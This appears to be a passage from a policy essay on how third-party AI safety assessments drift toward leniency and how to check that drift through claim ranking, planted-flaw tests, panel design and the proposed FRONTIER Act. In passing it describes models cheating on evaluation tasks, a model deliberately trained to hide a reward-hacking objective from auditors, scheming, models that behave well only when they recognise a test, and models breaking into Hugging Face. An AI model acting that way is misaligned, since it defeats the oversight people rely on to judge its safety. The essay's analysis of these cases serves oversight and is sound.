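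It isn't always clear which result a developer would prefer. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 when METR stopped counting tasks on which the model had cheated. The higher figure makes the model look more capable but also more dangerous. A company could cite the higher figure to customers and the lower one to regulators, so readers need both figures and the reason they differ.

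OpenAI handled disagreement more openly when it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. It asked outside experts to review its tests of how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harm. OpenAI says it then recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Readers could therefore see some of the rejected criticism, though in OpenAI's words.

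To check whether developers' editing has become more generous, researchers would need the assessors' original reports on several generations of models. Some may become available, because one of the contracts that OpenAI quoted lifts confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. Starting in 2027, red-teamers who signed such terms in 2025 could publish some of what they learned, and researchers could compare it with the system cards of the time.

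## How the rating safeguards would work for AI assessments

Publishing assessors' original reports would show when a developer had softened them, but it wouldn't make a lenient assessor stricter. Other fields have tried to make raters stricter with quotas on top ratings, panels that compare drafts, consequences for inaccurate raters and payment from a central pool. Most of these methods suit raters with many subjects, such as a colonel who rates dozens of captains. An AI assessor may assess only a handful of developers, and a wrong verdict on one of them could do far more harm than a wrong promotion.

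### One top place for five developers

A cap like the Army's limits the number of top grades regardless of what the raters think. Suppose an AI assessor rates five developers and can give only one the top grade. The best of the five gets it even if all five are unsafe. If each developer independently has a 20% chance of being safe, there is a 33% chance that all five are unsafe and one of them still gets the top grade. If each has an 80% chance, four are safe on average, and about three of those don't get the top grade.

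A promotion board has a fixed number of places to fill, so it mainly needs to know which captains are better. An insurer or a government can reject every model, so it needs to know whether a model is safe enough.

Ranking developers could also discourage them from helping each other, much as forced distributions led to sabotage in laboratory experiments. A company that finds an attack on its own model might keep quiet about it if it also works on a rival's model.

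The Marine Corps method, which compares each score with the rater's earlier ones, wouldn't solve the problem. A dangerous model could get a good relative score if the assessor had rated more dangerous ones before.

### Ranking claims instead of companies

An assessor can instead rank the parts of one developer's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument in which evidence supports specific claims and the claims support a conclusion, such as that a model poses little risk of catastrophe. An assessor who has to rank the claims from strongest to weakest can't describe them all as equally solid, however good the case is. Because the ranking covers only one developer's claims, no developer is ranked below another.

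METR pointed out weak parts of Anthropic's reasoning by choice, and a ranking rule would make a less candid assessor do something similar.

The list should include claims that developers usually leave unstated. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These include the assumptions that the developer has considered every serious threat, that the test tasks resemble the real danger, and that the testers drew out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well, and that regulators should stop development when the justification is inadequate. Someone who thinks stopping development is too strict could still use their list, because an assessor can't rank an assumption that nobody has written down.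 OpenAI's *Trustworthy third-party evaluations* similarly asks that reports state which claim the test setup was meant to examine.

Some of the claims may concern how the developer trained the model. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model won't be enough to detect scheming, and that outsiders should assess the training run or verify the developer's claims about safety. The assessor would look at intermediate versions of the model, the rewards used in training and the developer's response to any warning signs. Apollo plans to offer such assessments itself, so it has an interest in promoting them, but an assessor who sees only the final model can't check claims about its training.

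A ranking still doesn't show how good the claims are, since even the strongest claim in a bad safety case may be false. How much the weakest claim matters depends on how the argument combines the claims. Suppose three independent claims have a 95%, 90% and 60% chance of being true. The conclusion has only a 51% chance of holding if it needs all three, but a 99.8% chance if any one of them is enough. The assessor should therefore also state whether the conclusion would still hold if the lowest-ranked claims were false.

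Developers could game the ranking by merging a weak claim with a strong one, so the assessor should draw up the list of claims. If the list stays similar from year to year, readers can also check whether the assessor's criticism of the same weak claim gets milder.

### Panels that write before they talk

Calibration committees made company ratings more consistent but also squeezed them into a narrower range, and many members knew little about the employees being rated. A panel of AI assessors could do better if each member examined the same evidence and wrote a verdict before hearing the others. They would then confer, revise their verdicts and publish both versions, so that readers could see whether the discussion had corrected a mistake or pressured the strictest member into being more lenient.

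*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives a rough guide to how often honest experts disagree, though it covers proposals for AI safety research instead of safety cases. The study tested whether AI models could judge such proposals, and used expert opinions for comparison. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Each proposal had four scorers, who rated it from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

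To measure agreement, the team checked whether a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two people in the other pair.

| Preferences compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Final set of 92 pairs of proposals | 77% |

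The researchers' first impressions agreed at a rate close to the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues report that discussion didn't improve agreement overall. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, and that result comes from just 65 comparisons. Two people who discuss their views may also settle on one that another pair wouldn't share.

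The 77% figure applies to an even more select group, because for the final set the team kept only pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A more common measure of agreement gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. An AI assessor facing a close decision should expect agreement to be lower than either figure.

If there is a right answer and two experts each find it independently with probability *a*, they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Agreement of 77% then implies that each expert is right about 87% of the time. Three such experts would all agree on about 65% of comparisons and would have a 1.4% chance of all agreeing on ten in a row. If a panel never disagrees about difficult questions, its members probably conferred too early or share a bias.

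This reasoning doesn't carry over directly to verdicts of acceptable or not acceptable. Two assessors who each approve 90% of claims at random will agree 82% of the time without reading any evidence, so agreement can rise simply because verdicts have inflated. Assessors can't approve everything when they have to say which of two claims is weaker, so a panel should compare its members' rankings as well as their verdicts.

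The recorded discussions also suggest which disagreements a panel can resolve. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing about earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. Honest assessors may still disagree about these after a long discussion, and readers learn more from a report that describes the disagreement than from one that only averages the assessors' judgments.

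A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. With more time they would probably have misread less, but they might still have disagreed as much about the future. But panels of people are expensive, especially in a field with a few hundred specialists, and each additional assessor is another organisation that could leak the developer's secrets. AI judges aren't yet a good substitute, since the best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time.

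### Tests with planted flaws

Paying raters for accuracy worked in experiments where researchers soon knew the right answer. With AI, the right answer may only emerge years later, through a catastrophe, or never. An examiner can get around this by planting known flaws in a model, or in the evidence about it, and counting how many the assessor reports. The examiner might delete a failed test from a chart or count a missing survey answer as a "no", a mistake METR found in Anthropic's real evidence.

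*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a version of this that Anthropic tried in 2025. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. They then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

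Four teams and one model are too few to measure anyone's skill. If each team had a 50% chance of success, at least three would succeed 31% of the time. But the team with the least access failed, which is concerning because most AI assessors work through an API. A planted-flaw test should give assessors the same access they have in real work, because extra access would overstate how well they find flaws in practice.

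A test with more flaws is more reliable, assuming an assessor is equally likely to find each flaw and finding one doesn't change the chance of finding the others.

| Share of flaws the assessor typically finds | Chance of finding at least 17 of 20 | Chance of finding at least 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 92% |
| 80% | 41% | 74% |
| 60% | 1.6% | 34% |

With 20 flaws and a pass mark of 17, the test separates the strong assessor from the weak one well. With only five flaws, the weak assessor passes a third of the time. The strong assessor still fails the longer test 13% of the time, but allowing one retake would reduce that to about 2% and raise the weak assessor's chance of passing to only about 3%.

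Repeating the test every few years at the same difficulty could detect inflation directly. An assessor who went from finding 90% of flaws to 80% would be less than half as likely to pass, even though the decline might go unnoticed in ordinary reports.

If assessors were rated only on the flaws they find, those who object to everything would score well. The examiner should therefore include sound evidence alongside the flawed evidence, and limit how much of the sound evidence an assessor may wrongly criticise.

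An assessor's honesty is harder to test than their skill. An assessor who knows about the test has no reason to hide what they find, because no client will be offended. Assessors face the same problem with models that recognise a safety test and behave well for it. To measure leniency, the examiner would have to plant flaws in the evidence for a real assessment, where the assessor has a client to please. The developer would have to cooperate without warning the assessor, and the examiner would have to reveal the flaws before anyone relied on the report.

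Assessors would also learn which flaws examiners tend to plant. If every test contains a doctored chart, assessors will check charts carefully and may spend less time on whether the developer has overlooked a kind of danger. Such an oversight may be the most serious flaw, and it is hard to plant because the examiner has to think of the danger first.

### Who chooses and who pays

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes paying AI assessors from a central pool, as researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. Frontier developers would contribute to the pool, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start.

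An assessor paid by the fund would depend less on any one developer. But the Forum is an industry body, so the companies could still jointly influence who gets paid. The fund also can't force a company to give an assessor access. If OpenAI could refuse the assessor the fund chose, that assessor would still have a reason to keep OpenAI happy. Central payment would work better if the fund or a regulator could also decide which assessor a company gets.

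### Assurance levels and voluntary conditions

Existing proposals for AI assessments deal mostly with access and independence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. They recommend the first, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible; at the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

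These labels would let readers see that "low risk" means less after a few weeks of API testing than after a thorough examination of the company. They would also reveal one kind of falling standard, since an assessor who gave the same verdict with less access would have to print a lower level. But because a level describes only the assessor's access, it wouldn't show whether the assessor had excused the problems they found. The levels could also inflate if assessors began to label first-level work as second-level.

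Brundage and colleagues would leave that problem partly to an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. This body could revoke an assessor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public studies of how good the audits are. The oversight body would be well placed to run planted-flaw tests and re-rate old cases. Without those or similar checks, it could end up only reviewing paperwork, as New York City's regulator did with the audits of hiring software.

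The paper also recommends that an audit's conclusion expire automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. This would stop a developer from quoting an old verdict about a system that has since changed, though it wouldn't make assessors stricter.

The September 2026 letter from the AI Evaluator Forum focuses on embedded evaluators. It says they should control their own text, have no other significant business with the company, and be able to speak to its board without going through management. The company should protect them from retaliation for unflattering findings, and their funding should be secure enough to survive such findings. Redactions should be temporary and limited to a few purposes, such as security and customers' privacy.

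These conditions would make it safer for an honest evaluator to be strict, but they would expose a lenient one only where several evaluators examine the same question and publish their differences. The letter came from people with a stake in its terms, including the heads of evaluation organisations, though many academics also signed it.

The Forum points to a standard called AEF-1 as a model for such terms and cites Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. Common terms would make reports easier to compare, since different verdicts would be less likely to result from different contracts. Some assessors also have their own rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms* bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. But assessors have to enforce such a rule on themselves, and the rule covers only personal holdings, not the organisation's wish to be invited back.

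### What Congress has proposed

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would turn several of these ideas into law, with two layers of outside review. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether the plans are adequate and report at least every six months.

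The bill has some strong protections against inflation:

- The verifier would send each report to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it before the government saw it.
- To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its methods in writing, and it would have to keep its reports and supporting material for at least five years. Both would help researchers to re-rate old cases.
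- The Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one.
- The developer would have to describe and justify its redactions in the public version, and officials could challenge any that went too far.

However, the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. The bill bans result-based payment for the yearly audits and calls for conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers, but neither prevents a developer from picking the most lenient licensed verifier. The bill also doesn't require planted-flaw tests or central payment. The Under Secretary could probably add some of these safeguards through the licensing rules.

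Verifiers would be held accountable mainly through their licences. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out not to limit catastrophic risk enough. The verifier could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This would give verifiers a good reason to be strict, but it would also tempt them to list every conceivable weakness. Readers would then struggle to find the serious ones, unless the verifier also had to rank them.

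The threat of losing a licence may also be weak if only two or three organisations hold one, because revoking a licence could leave a developer with nobody to hire. Lawsuits would do little to deter verifiers either, because the bill makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct.

The bill defines risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it, which could produce something that looks a lot like inflation. Suppose one year's model has expected benefits of $10 billion and an expected loss from catastrophes of $1 billion, and a later model has expected benefits of $100 billion and an expected loss of $50 billion. Both are acceptable, though the expected loss has grown fiftyfold. The verifier has applied the law correctly each time, but a reader who takes "acceptable" to mean "low risk" will miss the change.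 Publishing the verifier's risk estimate separately from its benefit estimate would solve this.

Supporters expect the bill to create a new profession. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. They believe a market for verification would attract engineers and auditors and help insurers cover AI risks. More expertise outside the companies would help, but when clients choose their assessors, a larger market also makes it easier to find a lenient one. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of events.

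OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. An honest company can benefit from a rule that also binds its rivals, just as the Army's senior raters could benefit from a cap, so OpenAI's support doesn't mean the bill is weak.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, one House Democrat pushed for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

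If the federal bill passes, it could replace the Illinois audits due in 2028. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as third-party auditing, and it names the Illinois law as one of the targets. The yearly federal audit is very similar to the Illinois one, so readers might not lose much. But a single national system would remove the chance to compare audits done under different rules.

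### Grades that no developer orders

An assessor who works only from the outside doesn't need a developer's permission. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies twice a year on their safety practices, in the hope that public comparison will push them to improve. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded 37 indicators in six categories, mostly from public evidence and a survey of the companies.

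eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic got the top grade, a C+, and that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. METR, by contrast, has agreed with all four of Anthropic's claims about overall risk. These results are compatible because METR judged the danger from particular models, while the Index judged how responsibly whole companies behave. A company could have poor plans for superhuman AI even if its current model is too weak to cause a catastrophe.

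The Index's reviewers have little to lose by being strict, but their grades may be too harsh when evidence is missing, because they can't give credit for safeguards they don't know about. None of the three companies with an F answered the survey, and neither did Alibaba. But a company with good safeguards has a strong incentive to describe them, so silence is some evidence of poor practice. The institute also campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, which could make it more likely to choose demanding indicators.

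The Index shows little sign of inflation so far. United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* reports that the top grade in December 2024 was a C, also for Anthropic. The rise to a C+ by summer 2026 could reflect better practices, different indicators or slightly milder reviewers. Because much of the evidence is public, a new panel could regrade the 2024 evidence to find out, which outsiders can't do with METR's reviews.

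The Index could also help check assessors whom developers hire. If their verdicts kept getting more favorable while the Index stayed flat on the same subjects, that would be a reason to look for inflation, though the assessors might have seen improvements that weren't public.

### The price of strictness

Developers and assessors can game all these safeguards. Developers can prepare for a known list of tests without making the model safer, and assessors can practise finding planted flaws. Changing the tests frequently makes gaming harder, but it also makes results harder to compare across years. An overseer could keep some tests secret and reuse them, while changing the rest.

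Stricter assessment may also make developers less forthcoming. Anthropic privately admitted the problems with one of its experiments to METR. A developer who expects every admission to end up in a report to the government may instead let lawyers answer the assessor's questions. A large developer could face fines of up to $1 million a day under the *FRONTIER Act* for withholding documents or staff, but fines can't easily make engineers volunteer doubts that nobody asked about. Assessors could encourage openness by giving developers credit for faults they report themselves.

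Where access is voluntary, a strict assessor can also find fewer faults because fewer developers let it in. Suppose five developers each have one serious fault. A lenient assessor who finds 60% of faults and gets into all five companies will find three on average. A strict assessor who finds 90% but gets into only two will find 1.8 on average, and would need access to at least four to do better than the lenient one. Compulsory access would remove this trade-off for legally required audits, but assessors who work by invitation, as METR does now, would still face it.
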